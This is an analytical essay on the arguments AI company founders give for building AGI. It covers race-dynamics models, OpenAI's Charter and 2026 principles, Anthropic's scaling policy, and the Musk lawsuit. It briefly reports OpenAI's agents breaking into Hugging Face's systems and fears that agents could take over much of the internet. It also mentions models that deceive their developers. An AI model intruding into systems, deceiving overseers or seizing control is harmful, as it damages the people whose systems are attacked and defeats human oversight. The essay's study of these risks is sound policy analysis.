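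DeepMind's founders had little need to argue that someone else would build AGI if they didn't, because hardly anyone else was trying. Every later founder had at least one existing company to worry about. OpenAI's founders worried about DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014.

### OpenAI

In February 2015, Altman, who was then running the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Three months later he emailed Musk to say that he had been wondering whether people could be stopped from developing AI. He told Musk the answer was "almost definitely not" and that, if so, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, published by the newsletter Internal Tech Emails, reproduces the exchange from the court record.

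Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" to Musk. A nonprofit would hold the technology on behalf of the whole world, while the staff would earn what they might at a successful start-up. Altman thought he could recruit many of the 50 or so best researchers. Musk answered that the idea was "Probably worth a conversation".

By June, Altman planned a laboratory that would create the first general AI and use it to empower individuals, which he called "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". He was also preparing a letter on regulation, but suggested publishing it only after the laboratory had started. Musk replied "Agree on all", according to Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*.

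These emails are better evidence of motive than a press release, because neither man was writing for the public. But Altman was asking a rich man who already feared Google for support, so he had a reason to stress that danger.

OpenAI's public announcement in December 2015 was much gentler. It did not name a rival or mention extinction, though it said it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could damage society "if built or used incorrectly". The founders wanted a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests.

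In private, they still worried about who would control AGI. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes a 2016 email in which Musk wrote, "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress". In September 2017, during talks about a new company structure, Sutskever and Greg Brockman told Musk that OpenAI existed partly to "avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared his fear that Hassabis might create one, but they also feared that the proposed structure would let Musk become a dictator himself.

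Musk had told Sutskever and Brockman that he did not want to control the final AGI, and that their freedom to leave was their greatest power. They answered that once a company was on track to build AGI, it would matter far more than any individual who left. They also admitted that the prospect of making money within two or three years had kept them from raising the problem sooner. Musk replied within minutes that he would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to stay.

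Every founder in this exchange thought AGI would be safer under some people's control than others', but they disagreed about whose. A founder who starts a company because they don't trust the existing ones is also asking everyone else to trust the new one.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI added a reason for building AGI. It wrote that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective, because "policy and safety advocacy alone" would not be enough. *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by OpenAI's Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, reduced the case to two reasons: superintelligence would make the world much better, and stopping it would be risky and difficult. Because computing was getting cheaper and more groups were joining in, they thought a ban would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail, so they concluded that "we have to get it right".

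That conclusion depends on an ambiguous "we". If humanity can't avoid building superintelligence, then humanity has to get it right, but it doesn't follow that OpenAI in particular should build it.

### What the court decided about OpenAI's founding promises

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years and left in 2018. In 2024 he sued, accusing Altman and Brockman of stealing a charity by moving to a structure that includes a for-profit business. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that he asked the court to remove both men, undo the restructuring and return more than $130 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit. OpenAI's response included a November 2015 email in which Musk suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it.

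On May 18, 2026, an advisory jury in Oakland, California, found that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its findings. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a legal commentary, explains that the jurors had instructions to skip the question of whether OpenAI had broken its promises if they found the claims too late. As a result, no court has ruled on whether OpenAI abandoned its founding purpose.

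Both sides have exaggerated the result by claiming things the jury never found. In CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, Musk says he lost on a "calendar technicality" but that nobody following the case could doubt that Altman and Brockman stole a charity. OpenAI's lawyer said the verdict confirmed that the suit was a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor.

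Musk said he would appeal. By mid-August he had not filed a notice of appeal, according to Mondaq, and the court had not granted the separate final judgment he wanted so that he could appeal immediately. xAI's appeal to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, is in a different lawsuit, over trade secrets, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*.

The rest of the Oakland case is mostly about competition. Musk and xAI say that OpenAI and Microsoft shut out rivals through exclusive deals and by restricting what OpenAI's investors may fund. Gonzalez Rogers has questioned these claims, given how fierce competition in AI is, but she did not dismiss them. In July she appointed another federal judge, R. David Proctor, to mediate, according to MLex's (2026) summary of the order.

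Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) describes the Oakland case as closed, but only the claims about the charity seem to be closed. The article is mainly about a separate antitrust suit that Musk's companies brought against OpenAI and Apple in Texas. Apple settled in September, and OpenAI is due to face a jury on March 15, 2027.

### Anthropic

Amodei led research at OpenAI before he and several colleagues left to found Anthropic in 2021. Members of the founding team had helped discover scaling laws and led the work on GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT's first model, so they had already done much to speed up the technology that worried them. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says they founded the company because AI might matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions, "but we aren't confident it will go well".

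Anthropic's case for working at the frontier is more specific than OpenAI's and rests on the needs of safety research. Some of the worst problems, such as a model that deceives its developers, might appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models. In debate, for example, two copies of a model argue opposite sides and a person judges between them, which is useless if the model argues badly. Researchers also need to see how well safety methods work as models grow. If large models are very dangerous, researchers would need one to prove it.

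The last of these reasons would hold even if nobody could make AGI safe. In 2023, Anthropic treated the difficulty of the problem as an open question and planned to raise the alarm if the problem proved unsolvable. But evidence of danger reduces the danger only if other companies and governments act on it.

Anthropic also admitted that research meant to make AI safe could hasten the arrival of dangerous systems. It said it generally did not publish work that made models more capable. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research, releasing Claude only after the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. That restraint shows that a company can work near the frontier without always advancing it, though by late 2026 Anthropic was one of the companies leading AI development.

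Amodei's account from November 2026 is more confident. He writes that he joined the field in 2014 because he thought AI would speed up medical research, and soon began to worry about its risks. Other people asked whether the benefits were worth a fixed chance of disaster, as if building AI meant rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice". He came to think developers could change the odds, so how people built AI mattered as well as whether they did.

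In the same essay, Amodei says, "I believe it is possible to build AI safely". He lists this as a reason for not stopping, after the danger of letting authoritarian states build AI first and the benefits of the technology. But building AI safely could be possible and still unlikely. To justify founding a company, he needs his stronger claim, that the right choices can make the risks very small.

### xAI, Safe Superintelligence and Microsoft

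In March 2023, Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. He set up xAI the same month. When he presented the company in July, he said he would pause work on superintelligence if he could, but a pause did not seem realistic.

Musk also had an unusual idea of how to make AI safe. xAI's stated goal was to understand the true nature of the universe, and he argued that a system with that aim would want to keep people alive because a universe with people in it is more interesting than one without them. The argument depends on giving the system the right goal, which is an unsolved problem. It also depends on a curious system treating people well, which curiosity doesn't guarantee, since biologists dissect mice even though they find them interesting.

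Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They announced "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", and said this would keep commercial pressure away from their work. They also planned to increase capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. The company would have no chatbot to sell in the meantime, so it could hardly influence other developers through the market, and its strategy relied mainly on building superintelligence safely itself.

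Microsoft was not founded out of fear of AGI. It had already invested in OpenAI when it announced its own superintelligence team under Suleyman in November 2025. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks* quotes his promise of "humanist superintelligence" that would "work for, in service of, people and humanity", and reports that Microsoft wanted to depend less on others for its AI research and hardware.

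### The argument in five premises

The founders' statements fit together into one argument:

1. Someone will build AGI even if any particular group refuses to.
2. AGI's benefits will be very large.
3. Its risk depends on how developers build it.
4. A careful developer can make that risk small.
5. To influence how others build AGI, or to learn how to make it safe, people must work at the frontier.

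Therefore, careful people should build AGI.

The table shows which premises the founders or leaders of each company used in the statements above.

| | 1. Coming anyway | 2. Large benefits | 3. Risk depends on the builder | 4. Care can make it small | 5. Must be at the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepMind** | Not stated | Yes | Yes | Hoped for | Not stated |
| **OpenAI** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Promised only to try | Yes |
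| **Anthropic** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Open in 2023, yes in 2026 | Yes |
| **xAI** | Yes | Mostly scientific | Yes, through the AI's goal | Hoped for | Implied |
| **Safe Superintelligence** | Not stated | Implied | Yes | Yes | Not stated |
| **Microsoft** | Not stated | Yes | Yes | Implied | Not stated |

The founders' argument depends more on the premise that AGI will be built with or without them than on its benefits. If that premise is false, people could avoid the risk by not building AGI, and the founders would have to show that the benefits justify the risk. If it is true, the benefits matter less, because even a person who expected nothing good from AGI might join a careful company to make a disaster less likely. OpenAI's founders used the benefits mainly to support this premise, since a technology with such large expected benefits is hard to stop.

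The third premise is easy to accept, but it doesn't show that anyone should build AGI. If a reckless developer had a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careful one had a 60% chance, the risk would depend heavily on who built AGI, yet no sensible person would want either to go ahead. The fourth premise rules out cases like this, so it needs its own evidence.

The first and fifth premises are also in tension. Altman told Musk that he could recruit many of the 50 or so best researchers. If so few people mattered so much, they might have delayed AGI noticeably by all refusing to work on it. The founders have to believe that AGI would arrive just as soon without their company, but that their company can still make it safer. Both could be true, for example if a single company can't prevent AGI but can show others how to test it. But a founder can't simply assume that, and even a delay would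 have some value because it would give safety researchers more time.

### The missing premise

Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the new company's entry also lowers the total risk, counting how every other developer responds.

A company does not reduce the risk of an AGI catastrophe just by making its own models safe. Suppose two companies are building AGI, and each has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the other. The chance that at least one of them causes it is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. If a third company enters with perfectly safe models and its rivals carry on as before, the total risk is still 19%.

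No real company has zero risk. If the newcomer's is 1%, it is ten times as safe as either rival, but the total rises slightly, to 19.8%. In general, if *s* is the newcomer's risk and *q* is the risk of each rival after it enters, the total is

1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *q*)².

The newcomer can never reduce this total through *s*, which at best is zero. It can only do so by lowering *q*.

| What the two rivals do | Risk from each rival | Total risk |
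|---|---|---|
| **Nobody enters** | 10% | 19% |
| **Carry on as before** | 10% | 19.8% |
| **Hurry to keep up with the newcomer** | 12% | 23.3% |
| **Copy some of its safety practices** | 7% | 14.4% |

The numbers are invented, and real risks would not be independent, since companies use similar methods and could make the same mistake. But they show that a small effect on rivals can decide whether the newcomer does good or harm. Lowering each rival's risk from 10% to about 9.5% would be enough to justify its existence. If it made both rivals even slightly more careless, it would do harm however safe its own work was.

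The calculation changes if the first AGI determines what happens afterwards, perhaps because its owner could stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. Only the winner's care would then matter. With two rivals that each carry a 10% risk, the overall risk would be 10%. If a careful newcomer with a 1% risk had the same chance of winning as each of them, the overall risk would fall to (10 + 10 + 1) / 3, or 7%. The newcomer would lower the risk even if it influenced nobody, unless the race pushed each rival's risk above 14.5%.

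Altman's wish for someone other than Google to build AI first makes most sense on this view. But a company that could stop everyone else from building AGI would have the kind of power that Sutskever and Brockman called a dictatorship. Unless the founders found a way to give that power away, they would have reduced the risk of an accident by accepting a greater risk of tyranny.

### How a careful company might lower the total

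Amodei states the premise that most founders left unspoken. He writes that Anthropic, if it operated as he intended, could "reduce the overall risk from AI" compared with a world in which it did not exist. He also says that his strategy is not to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI, so it does not depend on Anthropic being first.

Amodei relies instead on influencing other companies, through what he calls the race to the top. Anthropic publishes safety methods that they can copy, and its detailed risk reports help the public judge the industry. It also competes for staff. When candidates accept a job because of one of Anthropic's practices, Amodei asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

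This mechanism is plausible, and the calculation above suggests that even modest influence could be enough. However, Amodei's evidence for it is weak. He has seen thousands of candidates and is well placed to know what they told him, but he names no practice that a rival adopted in this way. A rival can also become interested in a practice without changing anything. Amodei concludes that Anthropic's record validates its strategy, but he is far from a neutral judge of that.

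Amodei acknowledges that although a leading company can do more to pull others up, being ahead "also accelerates the field". The success that gives Anthropic influence could therefore raise *q* as well as lower it. Anthropic's effect on the field's pace has probably grown since 2021, because METR found that the company had roughly doubled its own rate of progress on well-specified tasks. To show that Anthropic has lowered the total risk, Amodei would have to estimate and compare both effects, and he has not published an estimate of either.

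The companies' history gives some reason to doubt this argument. Altman and Musk founded OpenAI because they did not trust Google with AGI. By 2024, people who had helped to found, fund or run OpenAI had started three more companies, Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence. Each founder could use the five premises to justify starting a company, and so could anyone who distrusts all of these companies today. If everyone who thinks they are more careful than the rest acts on the argument, many companies end up racing to build AGI. That does not prove that the founders made things worse, because companies less concerned about safety might otherwise have taken their place.

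### From OpenAI's Charter to its 2026 principles

To address this problem, OpenAI's 2018 Charter promised that if a careful project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it. A company that kept such a promise could enter the field without adding to the race at the most dangerous moment. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later cited the promise, along with a cap on what shareholders could earn, as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. OpenAI has since replaced the cap with ordinary shares.

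In April 2026, Altman published a new set of principles. They cover much of the same ground.

| | Charter, 2018 | Principles, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety research** | Do "the research required to make AGI safe" and get others to adopt it | Make safe systems and continue "great work on technical alignment" |
| **Caution** | Avoid uses that harm humanity | Minimise catastrophic and local harm, start cautiously, and relax limits "with more evidence" |
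| **Competition** | Warns of a late race "without time for adequate safety precautions" | No warning about a race |
| **A careful rival that is ahead** | "Stop competing with and start assisting this project" | No equivalent |
| **Working with others** | Cooperate with research and policy institutions | Expects periods of working with governments and "other AGI efforts" before going further |
| **Power** | Avoid concentrating power unduly | Resist concentrating power, and let democratic processes settle key decisions |
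| **Changing course** | Expects to publish less as safety concerns grow | Expects to change the principles, and promises to be open about it |

The new principles take a broader view of safety than the Charter, which treats it mainly as a research problem that comes with AGI. Altman also covers local harms and damage to society, and wants the public to adapt to each new level of AI before the next arrives. He traces this strategy, iterative deployment, to OpenAI's early language model GPT-2. OpenAI hesitated to release the model's weights because it did not know how they would affect society, a worry that Altman now calls misplaced. He concludes that developers learn from releasing systems in stages. That works well for mistakes that people can notice and repair, but much less well for a system that might do irreversible damage the first time.

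The principles are weaker than the Charter on competition. The Charter names a race as a danger, while Altman defends buying enormous amounts of computing power when revenue is still relatively small, because he wants everyone to have access to AI. He does expect periods in which OpenAI and others must solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This goes beyond the Charter in one respect, because under the Charter OpenAI would have helped a rival to finish AGI and nobody would have had to wait. But Altman does not say what would start such a period or who would decide that one was needed, whereas the Charter gave a typical condition for helping a rival, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

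The largest change is that the principles omit the promise to help a rival, although Altman did not formally withdraw it. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026 with that promise intact, and Altman does not explain which document prevails if they conflict. The principles also omit the Charter's statement that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", meaning that it must put humanity's interests first.

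A change in OpenAI's mission statement has attracted more attention than either. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI removed the word "safely" when it restructured as a for-profit business. This is weaker evidence that OpenAI's views changed than it sounds, because the Charter's own sentence about the mission also lacks the word, and Altman's principles discuss safety at length. Removing the word matters less than dropping a promise to act in particular circumstances.

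Even in 2018, however, the promise left OpenAI to judge whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to AGI, and to work out the details case by case. If OpenAI believed Amodei's June forecast of powerful AI within a year or two and considered Anthropic careful, the Charter's typical condition might already be met. But OpenAI would also have to concede that Anthropic was going to reach AGI first, even as OpenAI pursued its own goal of a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

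## The argument that someone else would build it anyway

The founders' argument depends on AGI arriving about as soon without them, since any delay would give safety researchers more time. People who say that someone will build AGI anyway may mean only that it will happen eventually, which is a weaker claim. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment.

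### Whether anyone could stop AGI

Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all now support some form of pacing AI development, so "someone else will build it" has become partly a prediction that their companies make about one another. Each company makes the prediction more likely to come true by acting on it.

American companies that agree to slow down together could face antitrust lawsuits. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists a joint pause as one way they could cooperate, and restrictions on output as one of the antitrust concerns that cooperation raises. Fear of a lawsuit may stop companies from trying even if a court would allow the agreement. Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on this in 2024. But Congress or the regulators could remove this risk by creating an exemption, so the legal risk doesn't make AGI inevitable.

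According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*, Amodei puts the gap between American and Chinese models at 6 to 12 months. If every American company stopped developing frontier models, Chinese developers could reach today's American frontier within about a year. They might then slow down, because they would no longer have a leader to copy. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does, especially on the question of whether China would push the frontier much further on its own.

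Mowshowitz also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant developer joined it. Such a pause would remove Amodei's fear that authoritarian states would build AI first. His other reasons for continuing, AI's benefits and his belief that people can build it safely, don't depend on AI being inevitable, so someone who shares his confidence could favour building AGI even if the world could stop. Someone who doesn't share it would need the fear about authoritarian states to be justified in order to support building AGI.

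### When people have held back

The closest precedent for the founders' reasoning is the Manhattan Project, in which the United States built the atomic bomb. Many of its scientists joined because they feared that Germany would build one first. The German programme was far behind. When the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned in late 1944 that Germany had given up, he left the project. Nearly all his colleagues stayed and finished the bomb, even though the original reason for building it was gone.

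Governments later did better at stopping the bomb from spreading. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. However, a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make and which inspectors can track. Advanced AI chips are also hard to make, but better algorithms let developers do more with the chips they have, and inspectors can't track algorithms the way they track bomb material. The nuclear powers also kept their own weapons, so this is a precedent for limiting how many countries build a technology, not for stopping all of them from building it.

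Biologists have voluntarily paused their own research. In 1974, leading scientists asked colleagues everywhere to suspend some experiments that joined genes from different organisms. Researchers complied until a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules the next year. They were a small community, mostly at universities, and the pause was short. Restraint on human cloning has lasted much longer, and nobody has shown that they have cloned a baby, but there is little demand for cloned babies.

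The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the most worrying precedent for an AI treaty. It had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union signed it and then ran an enormous secret biological weapons programme.

These cases show that people don't always build whatever they can. But none of them required anyone to give up a business like Anthropic, which the stock market valued at around $1.3 trillion soon after it went public in November, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

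### How a race erodes caution

Developers may race even when all of them would prefer to be careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows why with a simple model in which several teams compete to build the first AI and only the winner's AI matters. The model randomly assigns each team an ability between 0 and µ, and each team then chooses its level of caution, *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). A team's score is its ability minus its caution, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

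A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The *e* stands for enmity, which ranges from 0, where the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how able anyone is, including itself. If there are *n* equally cautious teams, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that cuts its caution by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning in a rival's place is worth *se* to it. But it has also added ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/*n*. The teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost:

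*se*/µ = 1/*n*, and so *s* = µ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

More rivals make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win and so has less reason to worry about its own carelessness, while the advantage of skimping on safety stays the same. With µ and *e* both set to 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams, 67% with three and 80% with five.

Information can also make the race more dangerous, because a leading team that sees a rival close behind gives up enough caution to stay in front. The table uses Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with µ = 2 and *e* = 1.

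| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody's ability** | 0% | 60% |
| **Only its own ability** | 33% | 67% |
| **Everyone's ability** | 42% | 67% |

Adding rivals doesn't always increase the danger. If teams know only their own ability, and ability matters much more than risk-taking, only weak teams cut corners. A weak team is unlikely to win when there are many teams. When µ is 5 and *e* is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%.

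The model should still discourage the founder of a careful company, because a new company adds a team to the race. In the version where nobody knows anyone's ability, a third team would have to cut everyone's enmity by a third to bring the risk back down to 50%. However, Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same motives, so their model can't represent a team that cares more about safety than the rest. It also doesn't let teams make agreements or inspect one another. In practice, information about rivals may be worth the danger if it lets companies check that everyone is keeping a promise to slow down.

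### When a worse disaster deters nobody

It seems natural to expect that a terrible enough danger would frighten everyone into waiting. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it might not. In Tan's model, two players each decide whether to deploy AGI first, which costs *I*. The AGI is safe with probability π, in which case it is worth *V*. Otherwise both players lose *D*. If the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are:

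Leader: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Follower: −(1 − π)*D*

Both players bear the expected cost of disaster, (1 − π)*D*, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. The player does better by leading whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is.

If π is 80%, *V* is 10, *I* is 1 and *D* is 100, the leader expects to lose 13 and the follower 20, so leading is better by 7. If *D* were 1,000, the leader would expect to lose 193 and the follower 200, so leading would still be better by 7.

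With *D* at 100, a player would deploy any AGI worth more than 1.25, even though only a value above 26.25 would justify the risk. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". With *D* at 1,000, the top of the range rises to about 251, so players deploy AGI against their own interests in more cases when the potential disaster is worse.

The result depends on Tan's assumption that if one player waits, the rival deploys AGI with the same chance of disaster. If nobody deployed it, both players would get 0, which is much better than losing 13. Tan acknowledges that the model describes a race already under way, and contrasts it with earlier work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who found that players can cooperate stably before a race begins if the harm from a disaster would exceed the benefit of being first. Because Tan assumes that someone else will build AGI, the model can't show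 that this is true, but it does show how dangerous the belief becomes when both players hold it.

In Tan's race, a player who waits still suffers if the rival causes a disaster. Nuclear deterrence differs because a country that doesn't attack can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

Tan's result also relies on the winner taking nearly everything. If the players had to share the value equally, neither would have a reason to rush. Tan proposes that developers put up money before deployment and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. To remove the incentive completely, they would have to put up twice *D*. Nobody could afford that if *D* is the cost of global ruin, but a smaller sum would still help.

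In the model, a company that thinks it is more careful than its rival has an extra reason to go first, equal to *D* times the difference in safety, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". If the company thinks its own AGI is 90% likely to be safe and its rival's only 80%, the premium in the example is 10. The company would then deploy even a worthless AGI to stop the rival from deploying one. Both companies may reason this way about each other, and a greater danger makes both hurry more.

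Tan predicts that smaller disasters won't slow the race, because the prize for winning remains. The evidence from 2026 is slightly more encouraging than that. One of Amodei's two reasons for wanting to slow down was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. But the slowdowns at his company and OpenAI have been short so far.

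### What a careful entrant has to achieve

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that without a careful company the risk of an AGI catastrophe is 20%. A careful company then enters, with a 40% chance of finishing first and a 10% risk of catastrophe if it does. If only the first AGI matters and the rivals' risk stays at 20%, the total falls to

0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 20% = 16%.

But the rivals now have another competitor and may hurry. If their risk becomes *r*, entry helps only if 4% + 0.6*r* is less than 20%, so *r* must stay below about 26.7%.

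| How the rivals respond | Risk if a rival finishes first | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Copy some safety practices** | 15% | 13% |
| **Carry on as before** | 20% | 16% |
| **Hurry a little** | 25% | 19% |
| **Hurry more** | 30% | 22% |

In this example, the company could make its rivals a third more dangerous before its entry did any harm. That margin shrinks quickly if the company has been too optimistic about itself. The limit on *r* would fall to 21.1% if its chance of finishing first were 10% rather than 40%, or to 21.3% if its own risk were 18% rather than 10%. The company could improve its chance of winning by working faster, but that might make its rivals hurry too.

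A new competitor can also raise *r* without making any rival more careless. If its entry brings AGI forward from 2032 to 2029, everyone loses three years of safety research.

### Keeping democracies ahead

Some people who accept that racing is dangerous still want democracies to win, because they fear what an autocracy would do with AGI. If AGI made its owner strong enough to overpower every other country, an autocracy that got it first could end free elections and human rights everywhere, perhaps permanently. After the 2025 AI summit in Paris, Anthropic said that "the need for democracies to keep the lead" should be central to the next one. A country that is a year ahead can also spend months on testing without falling behind.

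*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and Mark Zuckerberg's support for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

This argument could justify keeping the United States ahead of China, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic should try to beat OpenAI or Google. It is also a better argument for restricting chip exports than for speeding up research, because restrictions can widen the lead without reducing the time for safety. Amodei wants both the restrictions and a slower pace. A six-week delay across the whole American industry would use up between 12% and 23% of the lead he describes.

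In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing is a mistake even for a country that cares only about itself. They start with the opposing view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off cooperating. They then lower the payoffs for racing. The numbers are one country's payoffs and mainly show which outcomes are better for it.

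| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3 | 0 |
| **Race, as supporters see it** | 4 | 2 |
| **Race, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see it** | 3 | 1 |

When both sides race, the added danger lowers the payoff. Even if the winner's AI were aligned, a nuclear-armed rival could start a war to stop the winner, and a race doesn't leave enough time to make laws and treaties. If AI develops twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to study systems at each level of ability before more capable ones replace them. Tests for dangerous behaviour are of little use if the race keeps a country from stopping when a model fails them.

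Winning the race may not give the winner control of the world, which lowers the payoff for racing alone. A slightly better AI may not be enough to defeat a rival whose own AI is close behind. Spies could steal the winner's model weights, since AI companies can't yet keep out the most capable state hackers. A frightened rival could also sabotage or bomb the winner's data centres.

Their revised numbers alone don't justify holding back, because racing is still as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore rely on the claim that a country that races makes its rival more likely to race, which the table leaves out.

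This can reverse the answer. Suppose the rival would race 20% of the time if a country held back and 80% of the time if the country raced. If we treat the payoffs as exact quantities, which the authors don't intend, holding back is worth 2.4 on average and racing 1.4. If the rival would race half the time in either case, holding back is worth 1.5 and racing 2. The disagreement is largely about how much each country's choice influences the other's.

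Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, because they consider that scenario unrealistic. In 2025 they argued that the race had not begun, since governments were investing relatively little and many leading models had publicly available weights. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China still did not appear determined to race to superintelligence. If that's right, an American effort to get there first could start a race.

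Instead of racing, countries could threaten to sabotage any project that went too far, much as nuclear powers threaten retaliation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might buy time, but better algorithms would eventually let developers do without the huge data centres that make easy targets. A country might also bomb a data centre because it misunderstood what was happening inside. They prefer agreements that inspectors can check and governments can enforce, and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated during the Cold War. They don't estimate how likely such agreements are.

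### Whether rivals copy Anthropic

Amodei's answer to the danger of companies racing each other is the "race to the top". It should count as a success only if rivals adopt a practice because of Anthropic and the practice makes them safer. There is better evidence that rivals have adopted practices because of Anthropic than that those practices have made them safer.

The best early example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. The company promised to test its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and to hold back any model that lacked the safeguards it needed. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that other leading companies then issued their own versions, though they may have had several reasons for doing so. All these policies were voluntary, and each company could rewrite its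 own.

In 2023, Anthropic promised to define each safety level before reaching the one below it. When it released Claude Opus 4 under its third level of protection in May 2025, it had not fully defined the fourth. Anthropic told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated, and later added that it had defined which abilities would require the fourth level. But it had not published the detailed warning signs it had promised.

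The larger change came in February 2026, with version 3.0 of the policy. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and the new version relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

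One argument for the change is the founders' original one, that if a careful company stops alone, a careless one may take its place. But the old pledge was valuable as an example because it applied even when stopping would hurt the company. Under the new policy, Anthropic has the least obligation to stop when the race is closest, which is also when companies take the most risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

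Critics also say that Anthropic gave early supporters the impression that it would not push the frontier forward. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, reportedly understood this to be company policy. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it presented as an advance on the best models then available. Some employees have replied that holding back was a general aim at the time, not an explicit commitment. In a statement published in 2023, Anthropic promised every effort to avoid hastening dangerous technology but did not rule out releasing a leading model, which is consistent with that reply. Still, a company that raises money by emphasizing its caution should make clear which of its cautious policies are promises.

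Embedded evaluators are better evidence for the race to the top. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's to check its safety practices, and Altman quickly pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads of several AI companies signed later that month, recommended similar steps. The timing makes it plausible that Anthropic influenced these commitments. But Mowshowitz writes that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, because they want to protect trade secrets.

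Mowshowitz's more basic objection is that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. Amodei admits that a company that isn't in the lead can still draw rivals towards better safety practices, though less strongly. Anthropic could therefore give up some speed and keep part of its influence. Mowshowitz also suspects that some job candidates praise a safety practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would give rivals an exaggerated idea of how much the practice matters to recruits.

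So far, rivals have been most willing to copy policies and promises, which require them to give up relatively little. There is much less evidence that Anthropic can persuade them to slow down.

### The turn to pacing

Employees of AI companies called for pacing AI development in a letter in July 2026, and Amodei made his own case for it in September. In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones they had. He compares studying alignment on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued in September that current models are capable enough to be worth studying, and that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer.

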